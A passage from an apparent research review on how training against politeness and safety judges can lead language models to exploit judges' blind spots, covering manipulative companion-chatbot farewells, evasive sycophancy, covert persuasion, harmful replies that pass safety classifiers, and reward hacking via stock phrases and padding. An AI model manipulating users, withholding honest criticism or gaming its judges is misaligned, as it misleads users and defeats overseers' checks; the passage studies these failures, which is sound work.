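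Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger led people to write more in response to all the tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many were polite about it, even when the chatbot had pretended to grab them by the arm.

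Whether training encourages these tactics depends on what the developer rewards. If the reward were the number of messages, every tactic in the experiment would earn more than a plain goodbye. If it were user ratings, training might discourage some of them, because in a further experiment the manipulative farewells made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say they would stop using the app. These effects were strongest for needy and coercive messages. A politeness judge might also penalise the message with the grabbed arm, but it would have no reason to penalise "one more thing", which is courteous.

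The study doesn't show that training caused the behaviour. A company could have instructed its chatbot to keep people talking, and on several of the apps the researchers spoke to popular characters, some of which may have been designed to be clingy. Williams and colleagues cite public accounts of Chai and Replika training on user feedback, but Chai (13.5%) and Replika (31.0%) had much lower manipulation rates than PolyBuzz (59.0%) and Talkie (57.0%). The other companies may train on similar feedback without saying so, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that such training explains the differences between apps.

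### Sympathy in place of an answer

A model can also be sycophantic by saying nothing critical. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 200 Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model first commented on the post as a story about somebody else, then received the same post as a message from a user.

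The models often criticised the stranger but withheld the same criticism from the user. Claude did this with 27.7% of its critical judgments and Llama with 46.3%, with the other models in between. The reverse was much rarer. In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone he disliked from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the jury to convict. When asked about the juror as a stranger, a model called this highly unethical. When it addressed the juror himself and had a note that he had been feeling sad, it remarked on how he had kept his cool and said that some satisfaction was understandable.

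Information about a user's feelings made most of the models more sycophantic, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects. On the posts about conflicts, Gemini's sycophancy rate rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. Often the models offered sympathy and avoided giving an opinion, rather than endorsing what the user had done or thought. Li and colleagues call this evasive sycophancy.

Some of this may be tact, since a person in distress may need comfort before criticism. The first prompt also asked for a comment on the narrator's behaviour and the second didn't, so the difference between the two answers isn't due only to the audience. But someone who asks whether they did wrong and receives only sympathy may reasonably conclude that they did nothing wrong.

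Politeness training seems more likely to produce evasive sycophancy than contempt. A sympathetic non-answer contains nothing rude, while even carefully phrased honest criticism risks a lower score for tone. Li and colleagues did not test the effect of training, but they describe a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues that did. It found that expressions of sadness made models less accurate on factual questions and more likely to agree with users' mistakes, and that the effect was larger in models fine-tuned to be warm. This is the closest evidence here that training for a friendly manner can itself make a model less honest, even without a reward from users.

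### How much covert persuasion achieves

A chatbot that tries to influence people covertly may not succeed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

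Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate.

This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change most people's politics through everyday use, but it doesn't show that AI has little influence when people do engage with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which an AI was more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. Open persuasion also doesn't have to be manipulative, and Simon (2026) points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic,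 yet* that people often confuse the two. The 21-point shift therefore doesn't measure how well manipulation works.

The result is also weak evidence about flattery or emotional pressure. The covert chatbot had to wait for one particular subject and then argue against what the user believed, whereas a sycophantic chatbot can respond to any subject and agrees with the user. Someone who already wants to quit a job or stop taking medication may need only a little encouragement. The companion chatbots could keep people talking with one sentence, without changing their opinions. But that sentence delayed people by little more than a minute, and the experiment didn't measure the effect of repeated pressure over weeks.

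An average can also hide harm to a few people. If a chatbot changed the views of 2% of its users by 50 points and had no effect on the rest, the average change would be 1 point. Nothing suggests this happened in the political experiment, where the chatbot argued with everyone in the covert group. But a model that had learned to single out susceptible users, as the one in the therapy setting did, could seriously harm them and barely change the average.

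## Harm that remained after training against safety judges

Lee and colleagues trained models against judges of harmful content rather than politeness. The harm was mostly practical help with harmful requests, such as instructions for violence or crime. The judge's instructions also mention hateful and harassing content, but the results don't report these separately. The experiment is relevant to covert hostility because it measured where harm appeared when a judge supplied the reward.

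Most of the training used Jev, a commercial judge from the company TypeSafe. For a fixed question about a reply, Jev outputs only a probability, here that the reply is harmful. Developers can pair a cheap judge like this with a stronger one that reviews only the uncertain verdicts. Lee and colleagues set the cut-off at 93% confidence, so a reply passes without review if Jev's probability of harm is below 7%. They call a harmful reply that passes this way a confident miss, and these misses make up the judge's blind spot.

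### Share and amount

Two measures track the confident misses during training:

- gate-pass rate = confidently passed harmful replies ÷ all harmful replies
- passed-harm rate = confidently passed harmful replies ÷ all replies to harmful prompts

The gate-pass rate is the share of harmful replies that Jev confidently passes. Multiplying it by the proportion of all replies that are harmful gives the passed-harm rate. Early in one run, 10.3% of replies to harmful prompts were harmful and Jev confidently passed 14.3% of those, so the passed-harm rate was about 1.5%. Later, 3.0% were harmful and Jev passed 18.1% of them, so the rate was 0.54%. The gate-pass rate had risen while the passed-harm rate fell by almost two thirds, which is concentration, as in the invented example of hostile replies.

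Lee and colleagues counted a rise in the passed-harm rate as escape only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero. When the interval included zero, their procedure was to have people read a sample of the replies.

### What the judge missed before training

Before training, the researchers ran Jev on 1,609 replies that people had labeled, 267 of them as harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of the harmful replies (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A judge that makes only this kind of error won't teach a model to avoid harmless answers, but it leaves some harmful ones almost unpenalised.

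They also tested Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, two open classifiers that detect harmful requests and replies. With the thresholds set to send the same proportion of replies for review, Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 29 harmful replies and WildGuard missed 33. Llama-Guard-3 shared 15 of Jev's 30 misses, and WildGuard shared 16. If the errors were independent, the overlap would have been about three.

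The overlap doesn't prove that the classifiers learned the same mistake. Some replies are hard for any judge, and some may have doubtful labels. Both would increase the number of shared misses. But a developer who added either classifier as a second check would still have caught only about half of what Jev missed.

Raising the cut-off to 99% confidence reduced Jev's misses to 1.9% of the harmful replies, but increased the share of all replies that needed the stronger judge from 19.4% to 63%. A newer version of Jev made 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the earlier version.

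### Where the harm went during training

The researchers trained two small open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO for 300 steps. Of the 12,000 prompts, 40% were harmful, 30% were borderline and 30% were ordinary requests. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. On the other prompts, the reward was one minus the probability that the reply was a refusal.

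A model can satisfy a safety judge by refusing nearly everything if refusals aren't penalized. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a small model trained with a safety score from the classifier Qwen3Guard as its only reward. Its safety rate, as scored by a separate judge, rose from 43.8% to 99.7%, while its refusal rate rose from 6.5% to 95.2%.

Lee and colleagues used Qwen3Guard, which had no part in the reward, as their main reference judge. The other reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The researchers compared replies from the first 50 steps with those from the second half of training.

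Eleven runs used Jev's probability as the reward. Their training settings varied somewhat, and four of them added a reward for helpfulness. The passed-harm rate fell in all 11 runs by Qwen3Guard's labels, with a statistically significant drop in seven, and in ten runs by gpt-oss's labels. The gate-pass rate rose in nine runs by Qwen3Guard's labels, but in just six when a reply counted as harmful only if both reference judges labelled it harmful. The evidence that passed harm shrank is therefore stronger than the evidence that it became a larger share of the remaining harm.

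The researchers also tried a pass-or-fail reward, which was 1 if Jev gave the reply a less than 50% probability of being harmful and 0 otherwise. In other runs, WildGuard's probabilities replaced Jev's. The table shows two runs of Llama with each reward, scored with Qwen3Guard's labels. Each cell gives the early figure, then the late one.

| Reward | Harmful replies | Passed-harm rate | Gate-pass rate |
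|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, probability | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14.3% → 18.1% |
| Jev, probability | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 12.5% → 32.1% |
| Jev, pass or fail | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14.1% → 23.9% |
| Jev, pass or fail | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10.3% → 30.2% |
| WildGuard, probability | 8.8% → 0.4% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 3.1% → 55.2% |
| WildGuard, probability | 10.1% → 0.6% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.5% → 33.0% |

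The pass-or-fail reward led to escape in both runs, since the passed-harm rate rose significantly each time. It was also poor at reducing harm overall, and in the first run the total hardly changed. Even so, the trained models complied with 16.3% and 16.7% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, compared with 28.7% for the original model. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have seen an improvement and missed the escape.

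Every run began with the same model, but the early figures differ between rewards. They are averages over the first 50 steps, and the rewards had probably begun to take effect by then. The averages therefore partly hide any harm that training removed or added in the first few steps.

The results for WildGuard depend on the reference judge. According to Qwen3Guard's labels, harmful replies almost disappeared and the passed-harm rate hardly changed. The passed-harm rate rose in both runs according to gpt-oss's labels, from 0.95% to 2.01% in one and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other, but only the larger rise was significant. Most of the replies that accounted for the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such late replies unsafe.

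These replies are the experiment's closest parallel to a courteous insult, because only their opening is proper. But nobody checked by hand whether they were harmful. If gpt-oss judged them correctly, a probability reward can also lead to escape, and the choice of judge matters as well as the form of the reward.

### Why a pass-or-fail reward might do worse

Like the graded toxicity penalty in the 2023 experiment, a probability reward can separate replies that a pass-or-fail reward treats as equal. Suppose a harmful prompt draws eight replies: six refusals that Jev rates 1% likely to be harmful, one harmful reply that it misses and rates 5%, and one openly harmful reply that it rates 90%. With the pass-or-fail reward, GRPO gives the openly harmful reply an advantage of about −2.5 and each of the others about +0.35, so training encourages the missed reply as much as a refusal. With the probability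 reward, the missed reply gets about +0.24 and each refusal about +0.37.

The difference between the two rewards grows once open harm becomes rare. Suppose the next group consists of seven refusals and the same confident miss. All eight pass, so the pass-or-fail reward gives the model no training signal. The probability reward gives the confident miss a push of about −2.5 because it scores lowest in the group, even though the gap is only four percentage points.

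This explanation is conjecture, because it requires Jev to have rated confident misses as slightly more suspicious than refusals, and the researchers don't report whether it did. Across all replies, Jev ranked harm well, giving a randomly chosen harmful reply a higher probability of harm than a randomly chosen harmless one about 95% of the time. But the probability reward would favor a confident miss that Jev rated safer than a refusal.

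The evidence is better that pass-or-fail rewards waste training data. On Llama, 92% of the groups of eight replies to harmful prompts got identical pass-or-fail rewards, which gave GRPO no training signal. With the probability reward, the figure was 70–75%. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports the same problem in mathematics training, where 69% of groups of four answers gave no signal in the main run.

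Lee and colleagues add that the remaining pass-or-fail groups gave an oversized signal because their rewards were much more spread out (a standard deviation of about 0.41, compared with 0.06). That seems unlikely to explain the escape. The software they used divides rewards by the group's spread by default, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, and they kept that setting, so a wider spread shouldn't have produced larger updates.

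Lost signal explains why harm might persist, but not why passed harm rose. In the first pass-or-fail run, the passed-harm rate rose from 2.41% to 3.93%. If training had only removed the other harmful replies and left the rest in proportion, the rate could have risen to only about 2.8%.

The penalty for refusing may explain why the harm grew. It applied to 60% of the prompts and stayed graded in every run, even when the reward on harmful prompts became pass-or-fail. A model under steady pressure to comply, with little feedback on harmful requests, might start to comply with those too when Jev didn't flag the response. On one test, the models trained with the pass-or-fail reward refused 4.8% and 2.8% of safe requests, compared with 8.0% for the original model. But the models trained with the probability reward also refused fewer, 6.0% and 7.2%, and the researchers didn't test this explanation.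 If it is right, the harm grew because another part of the reward favoured it, as users' ratings favoured manipulation in the booking experiment.

### How far the result about reward form extends

The escape occurred in two Llama runs, and the researchers didn't try Jev's pass-or-fail reward on Qwen. They also trained both models on yes-or-no verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. The passed-harm rate then rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of these changes was significant.

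The increase on Llama was also concentrated in medical and mental-health prompts, which made up about a tenth of the harmful prompts. On these, the pass-or-fail reward raised the passed-harm rate by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points. On all other prompts, the rate rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points, which could be chance. By gpt-oss's ratings, there was no significant change on the health prompts. People often disagree about whether medical information is harmful, so part of the apparent increase may come from Qwen3Guard's strictness about health.

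Other studies of reward form have had mixed results. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 as rewards for training on medical and scientific questions. The ratings usually produced fewer groups with identical rewards, and models trained with them scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings weren't consistently more accurate.

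Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) got better results with pass-or-fail rewards in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They rewarded a model only if a judge found no contradiction between its answer and documents from the web. False claims in long answers fell by 39.3%, more than with graded rewards. They argue that partial credit encourages reward hacking, because a change of style can slightly raise the score. Their standard was stricter than that of the pass-or-fail version of Jev, which accepted anything it rated less than 50% likely to be harmful, whereas they withheld the whole reward for one false claim. A stricter threshold might have worked better with Jev too.

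Using a judge's probability estimate as the reward doesn't prevent models from exploiting an inaccurate judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics, using a judge's estimate of the probability that the answer was correct as the reward. A 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the smallest model's answers before training and 91% after, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were generally exploited less.

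In contrast, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, found no sign of reward hacking with a 26-billion-parameter judge that their company built. Training against the judge's probabilities raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 72.2% to 76.8%, about as much as training with the correct answers. But on problems the model mostly failed, the judge was overconfident, giving answers an average 28% chance of being correct when only 17% were.

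Both studies concern mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong. If the pattern also holds for politeness, politeness judges would be easiest to exploit with covert hostility, which they assess least accurately.

### What people and stronger judges found

Two people read 200 of Llama's replies from the last 50 steps of two runs with the probability reward. Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had marked unsafe or controversial 60 of these replies. The final human label was harmful for only eight of the 60, or 13.3%. Measured against the human labels, the reference judges overstated the number of confident misses seven- to ninefold.

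The audit also found two harmful replies among those that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had called safe, making ten confident misses in all. Lee and colleagues showed the ten to stronger judges. GPT-4o-mini caught none, and the far more capable GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one, which was the same reply. But GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of nine harmful replies that Jev had been unsure about. A better judge therefore helped mainly with the cases that Jev would have sent for review.

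One explanation is that the judges share a blind spot that even the best models still have. Another is that most of the ten replies weren't clearly harmful. The two readers' agreement was low (kappa = 0.21), and they never both labeled the same confident miss harmful. When they disagreed, the researchers used the label from one reader, chosen in advance. The ten replies can't settle which explanation is right, and the researchers say the blind spot seems to lie where people also find it unclear what counts as harmful.

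The audit also casts doubt on the passed-harm rate itself. Qwen3Guard had labeled only two of the ten replies unsafe, and controversial replies didn't count towards the rate, so the rate would have left out the other eight. Of the 18 sampled replies that did count, 16 were harmless according to the final label. A falling rate would still mean less real harm if these errors stayed constant during training, but they may not, because training changes what a model writes. The audit covered only the end of training with the probability reward. Nobody checked by hand whether the escape under the pass-or-fail reward was real.

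### Judges that make the same mistakes

Jev's errors overlap with those of other judges in ordinary grading too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had Jev and three inexpensive language models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated the errors. Some of these errors may be differences of interpretation, because on criteria with several grades the judges agreed more with one another than with the human graders.

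Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of judges is worth when its members make similar mistakes. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is good but far from the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give.

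Using judges from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that their errors are about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. A judge can also share errors with the model it judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. Likewise, a judge that sees nothing wrong with adding "for a beginner" to a compliment to an expert may accept it in another model's reply.

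None of these studies measured hostility, but they weaken the case for checking a politeness judge only with other judges. Two reference judges are still better than one, since gpt-oss flagged an increase in the WildGuard runs that Qwen3Guard had missed. If both had found no increase, their agreement would have been only weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

### Why the training record isn't enough

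*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer can't find the judge's blind spot from its verdicts alone. Suppose the same judge trains the same model in two cases, and the replies it accepts are all good in the first case but include some bad ones in the second. The judge gives the same scores in both cases, so training leaves the same record, and no program that reads only that record can tell the cases apart.

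The proof assumes that the record contains no other information about which replies are good. It doesn't rule out that a developer could find bad replies by reading them or by using a judge with different weaknesses. Moya and colleagues themselves propose audits that reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct, aiming to reduce the amount of accepted errors, not just their share.

Such an audit assumes that each reply has a correct label. The readers in the study by Lee and colleagues often couldn't agree on one, even with shared guidelines. Their kappa was 0.21, compared with 0.41 for condescension in news stories. The comparison is rough because the safety audit deliberately included many replies on which the judges disagreed. An audit for covert hostility would also need such replies, and its readers would probably disagree to a similar extent.

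The small scale of the experiments also leaves uncertainty. The two trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, each main condition had only two runs per model, and training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. A larger model might have learned to refuse harmful requests more thoroughly, or been better at finding replies that Jev passed.

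## Which stylistic weaknesses of a judge training exploits

Judges can overrate a style as well as miss a harm. If a judge gives slightly higher scores to long replies, or to replies that open with thanks, training will tend to make the model wordier or more effusive, even if nobody wanted that. The habits that models have picked up from judges suggest what training against a politeness judge would produce.

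### Stock phrases and excessive politeness

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained Llama and Qwen models on pairs of truthful and deceptive replies. In a typical example, a chatbot has information that a company's program is failing, and someone asks about it. A simulated grader chose between the two replies with the help of a lie detector, a probe that reads the model's internal activity. The grader chose the truth about 88% of the time when the detector flagged the lie, but chose the lie about 73% of the time when the detector missed it. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used its scores to train the chatbot.

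The grader did not take style into account, but the trained models still used stock phrases. GPT-4o reviewed batches of replies and found that the Llama models often opened with "Certainly" and closed with offers such as "Would you like additional information?" The smallest Qwen model began nearly every reply with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose".

Many of the Qwen replies were truthful, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a shortcut that earned high rewards regardless of content. "Unfortunately, I must disclose" usually introduces bad news, so it probably appeared in truthful replies in the training data. But a polite formula can introduce a lie just as easily. When a lawyer asked about the evidence in a case where a document had gone missing, a small Llama model replied, "Certainly, and I must confirm that all primary and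 secondary evidence is reliable."

The effect was mild in the Llama models and weakest in the largest ones. Some of the phrases appeared before reinforcement learning. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave almost the same reply before and after training, beginning "Unfortunately, no. I must disclose". Training may therefore have made some existing habits more common instead of creating new ones.

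Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) saw a much stronger effect in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line of everyday conversations, and used the original version of the model as the judge. The judge compared each prediction with what the person had actually said, giving one point for a similar meaning and another for including the same information.

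The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model reasoned before answering. Meanwhile, the replies became long and full of needless questions, repeated affirmations and what the researchers call "excessive politeness". Two people compared 100 lines from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The original model's lines won 36.5% of these comparisons, and lines from the models trained with the judge won none.

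Neither of the judge's two criteria measured politeness or brevity. A reply that repeats and affirms everything in the conversation is probably less likely to omit something the judge checks for. The politeness may be a side effect of the extra length.

Gandhi and colleagues tried to fix the problem with filters and a length-based reward. These stopped some of the simpler tricks, but others took their place. Claude Opus 4.5 was harder to fool, but it was too expensive to use in training. The small judge had not looked especially bad beforehand, since its scores on 100 samples correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5. The researchers had also considered rewarding style directly, but gave up the idea because even Claude's style ratings correlated with people's at only 0.35. Politeness may be easier to rate than style in general, but developers should check this before using politeness ratings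 as a reward.

Training against a checklist can also produce padding. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines judges that mark replies against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes a result from this paper in which about 90% of the weight went to criteria that a reply could meet by including something, such as a particular fact. After training, the judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's replies were more complete, but less accurate and much less concise.

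Some of the criteria concerned safety, such as whether the reply advised the user to consult a doctor. A model could meet these by adding a standard disclaimer to every answer. Similarly, if a rubric gave credit for thanking the user, a model could meet that criterion by thanking everyone.

Neither Hollinsworth and colleagues nor Gandhi and colleagues report that their models became contemptuous, but they weren't looking for contempt. Someone who asks a simple question and gets a paragraph of reassurance may well feel patronized.

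### Length and tone in current judges

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer replies that are no better, and sentiment bias as judgment that varies with emotional tone instead of accuracy. Length bias is now far from universal. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favored padded answers, Claude favored shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All of them correctly preferred complete answers to truncated ones.

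The newest judges tend to penalize padding. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) showed judges two correct answers to the same question, one clearer and more coherent than the other. It then replaced the better answer with versions that GPT-4 Turbo had padded or rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to or subtracted from the better answer's share of verdicts.

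| Judge | Better answer padded | Better answer made emotional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +9 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | −4 | −61 |
| Five language models from 2026 (median) | −12 | −68 |
| Jev | −9 | −73 |

The change in how judges treat padding makes the result from Gandhi and colleagues less worrying for developers who can afford a strong judge. The result matters more for those who use a small, cheap judge, as many do because training requires so many verdicts.

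The figures for tone are harder to interpret. One of the angry rewrites begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" A politeness judge should mark this down. The rewrites may also have made the better answer less clear, and clarity was its main advantage. As Lukassen and colleagues point out, only rewrites that keep clarity constant could show how much of the effect comes from tone.

These judges were told to assess overall quality, so they might also mark down effusive thanks. A judge told to assess politeness probably wouldn't. But instructions don't fully control a judge. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to ignore length, and the 2026 models still penalized padding.

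A bias can also affect training without changing a verdict. The study included eight decision models of Jev's kind. In four of the tests, including the one for tone, a typical decision model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts. These shifts would alter the reward if training used the probability, and a developer who compared only verdicts would miss them. The decision models and the 2026 language models also tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, so a second judge might share the weakness, as with the blind spots of safety judges.

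### Which weakness training finds first

A model won't necessarily exploit a judge's largest bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives judges known biases and tracks how soon a model exploits them. The reward is an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for one feature, such as blessing phrases or praise for the model's own answer.

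On health questions, the model began to exploit the bonus for blessings after about 68 training steps and the bonus for self-praise after about 460. On instruction-following tasks, it never exploited the bonus for blessings. The researchers suggest that blessings were too rare there for training to reinforce them.

They also found that training exploited a feature sooner if the feature tended to appear in good answers. At the start of training, blessings were about as common in good answers to health questions as in poor ones, while self-praise was less common in good answers. Because training reinforces good answers, it also spreads any habits that appear in them. This explanation fits the six runs in which the model exploited a bonus, but six runs are too few to establish it.

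Ordinary training raised the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for blessings raised it only to 43.2.

If Wang and colleagues are right, open contempt should spread slowly, because a reply that belittles the user is seldom a good answer in other respects. Courtesy and some forms of condescension don't have this disadvantage. For example, a condescending explanation can be accurate but much too simple for the person who asked.

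### Predicting the first exploit

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested whether a developer could predict the first exploit before training. They calculated exposure by multiplying the production rate by the false-acceptance rate. They then multiplied exposure by 256, the number of replies in a training step, to estimate how many replies the judge would wrongly accept per step.

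The judges in these experiments graded mathematics by comparing a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers with the correct ones. Some judges accepted nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The study covered 14 such patterns, but the model produced them on its own in only 19 of 174,760 replies. The researchers therefore added each pattern to 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples in an earlier round of training.

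Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take off had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-acceptance rate in six of these runs and the highest production rate in two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither measure but had the highest product of the two. The researchers also recorded predictions for six new runs with only two seeded patterns, and the predictions based on exposure were correct in all six.

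No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became much more frequent in the main runs. The exact figure probably depends on the model and the training method, but the result shows that a judge can have a serious flaw that training never exploits, because the model hardly ever produces the text that would reveal it.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether training would exploit it. On hard problems, training exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) similarly found that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would hold up as a training signal.

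Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the replies to hard prompts and nearly two thirds of the replies to easy ones. Because GRPO gives rarer successes more weight, it reinforced an accepted trick about 2.6 times as strongly on hard prompts as on easy ones. On easy prompts, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

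Exposure doesn't predict what happens later in training. In several runs, a second pattern followed the first and sometimes replaced it, and the judge always accepted the second more often. A pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average reply in its group. So once the first pattern fills most of the group, a new pattern can spread only if the judge accepts it more often than the first.

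These experiments used one small model, nonsense the researchers had seeded, and problems with definite answers. Contempt is far more varied than a lone brace, so its false-acceptance rate is harder to measure. Even within one of the 14 patterns, the judge's acceptance rate for a particular string could differ from the average by up to 67 percentage points. The judge could therefore accept a particular contemptuous phrase almost every time, even if its average acceptance rate for veiled contempt were much lower.

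### Effusive courtesy and veiled contempt

The following example uses invented figures to illustrate how the formula might apply to a politeness judge. Suppose a chatbot is effusively courteous in 20% of its replies and the judge accepts 95% of these. With 256 replies per step, the exposure is 256 × 0.20 × 0.95, or about 49. Suppose the chatbot also expresses veiled contempt in 0.1% of its replies and the judge accepts 70% of those. The exposure for the contemptuous replies is 256 × 0.001 × 0.70, or about 0.2 per step, or one accepted reply every five or six steps.

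Training would have about 270 times as many chances to reinforce the courtesy as to reinforce veiled contempt. At this rate, the judge would accept only about 54 veiled-contempt replies in 300 steps. In the mathematics runs, every pattern that spread rapidly had first appeared in at least 234 accepted replies.

Veiled contempt would also face stronger competition. If the judge accepts 90% of all replies, effusive courtesy has a small advantage with 95%, while contempt is at a disadvantage with 70%. Training would then make contempt rarer, even though the judge misses most of it. As effusive courtesy spread, the average acceptance rate would approach 95%, and contempt would fall further behind. (The courtesy might spread slowly too, since its own advantage is small.)

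A hostile starting model would produce contempt more often, which would give training more chances to reinforce it, but that might not be enough for the model to learn covert hostility. In the 2023 toxicity experiment, about 89 of every 256 replies from the starting model were toxic and would have passed the classifier that supplied the penalty. Training with the penalty alone still cut undetected toxicity by more than half, probably because harmless replies received higher rewards. Frequent undetected hostility is dangerous mainly when harmless replies receive lower rewards than hostile ones.

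Hostile prompts can create that situation, especially when a courteous reply would fail the task, as with the request for a slogan against immigrants. The table compares ordinary prompts with requests for a put-down of a colleague, where a reply needs both a good politeness score and the user's approval. Its figures are invented, on the assumption that all 256 replies answer the same kind of prompt.

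| Prompts | Style of reply | Produced | Accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Effusive courtesy | 20% | 95% | 49 |
| Ordinary | Veiled contempt | 0.1% | 70% | 0.2 |
| Requests for a put-down | Effusive courtesy | 20% | 5% | 2.6 |
| Requests for a put-down | Veiled contempt | 10% | 70% | 18 |

When users request a put-down, veiled contempt appears in training seven times as often as courtesy. If the reward accepts only a fifth of all replies to these requests, training also strongly reinforces each accepted reply, as it does on the hard mathematics problems. Simulated users' ratings favored flattery in a similar way.

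Few training prompts are likely to be of this kind. If they made up one in twenty, the exposure of veiled contempt across the whole step would fall from 18 to about 0.9. That is below the level at which any pattern spread rapidly in the main mathematics runs, but the accepted put-downs would still be strongly reinforced within their own groups. The model might learn to write veiled put-downs for users who ask for them and remain civil to everyone else.

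Condescension could also spread without earning extra reward. Suppose that one in twenty effusively courteous replies is patronizing and that the judge scores these as highly as the rest. If training raised effusive courtesy from 20% to 80% of all replies, patronizing replies would rise from 1% to 4%. That would count as escape, even though the judge never scored contempt above respect. On ordinary prompts, this route is more plausible than one through rare, deliberate-sounding put-downs, because it requires only that the judge overrate courtesy and fail to detect when it demeans someone. Nobody has measured how often effusive replies are patronizing. The annotators who compared the over-polite lines with real conversation judged only which were more natural and appropriate.

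## Anger and toxicity in a model's internal activity

Judges and human readers see only the text a model writes, but anyone who runs the model can also record the numbers it computes while producing that text. If a model represented contempt while writing a courteous reply, the contempt might be detectable in those numbers.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed search for emotions in a model's internal activity. The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes the model.

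### Vectors for 171 emotions

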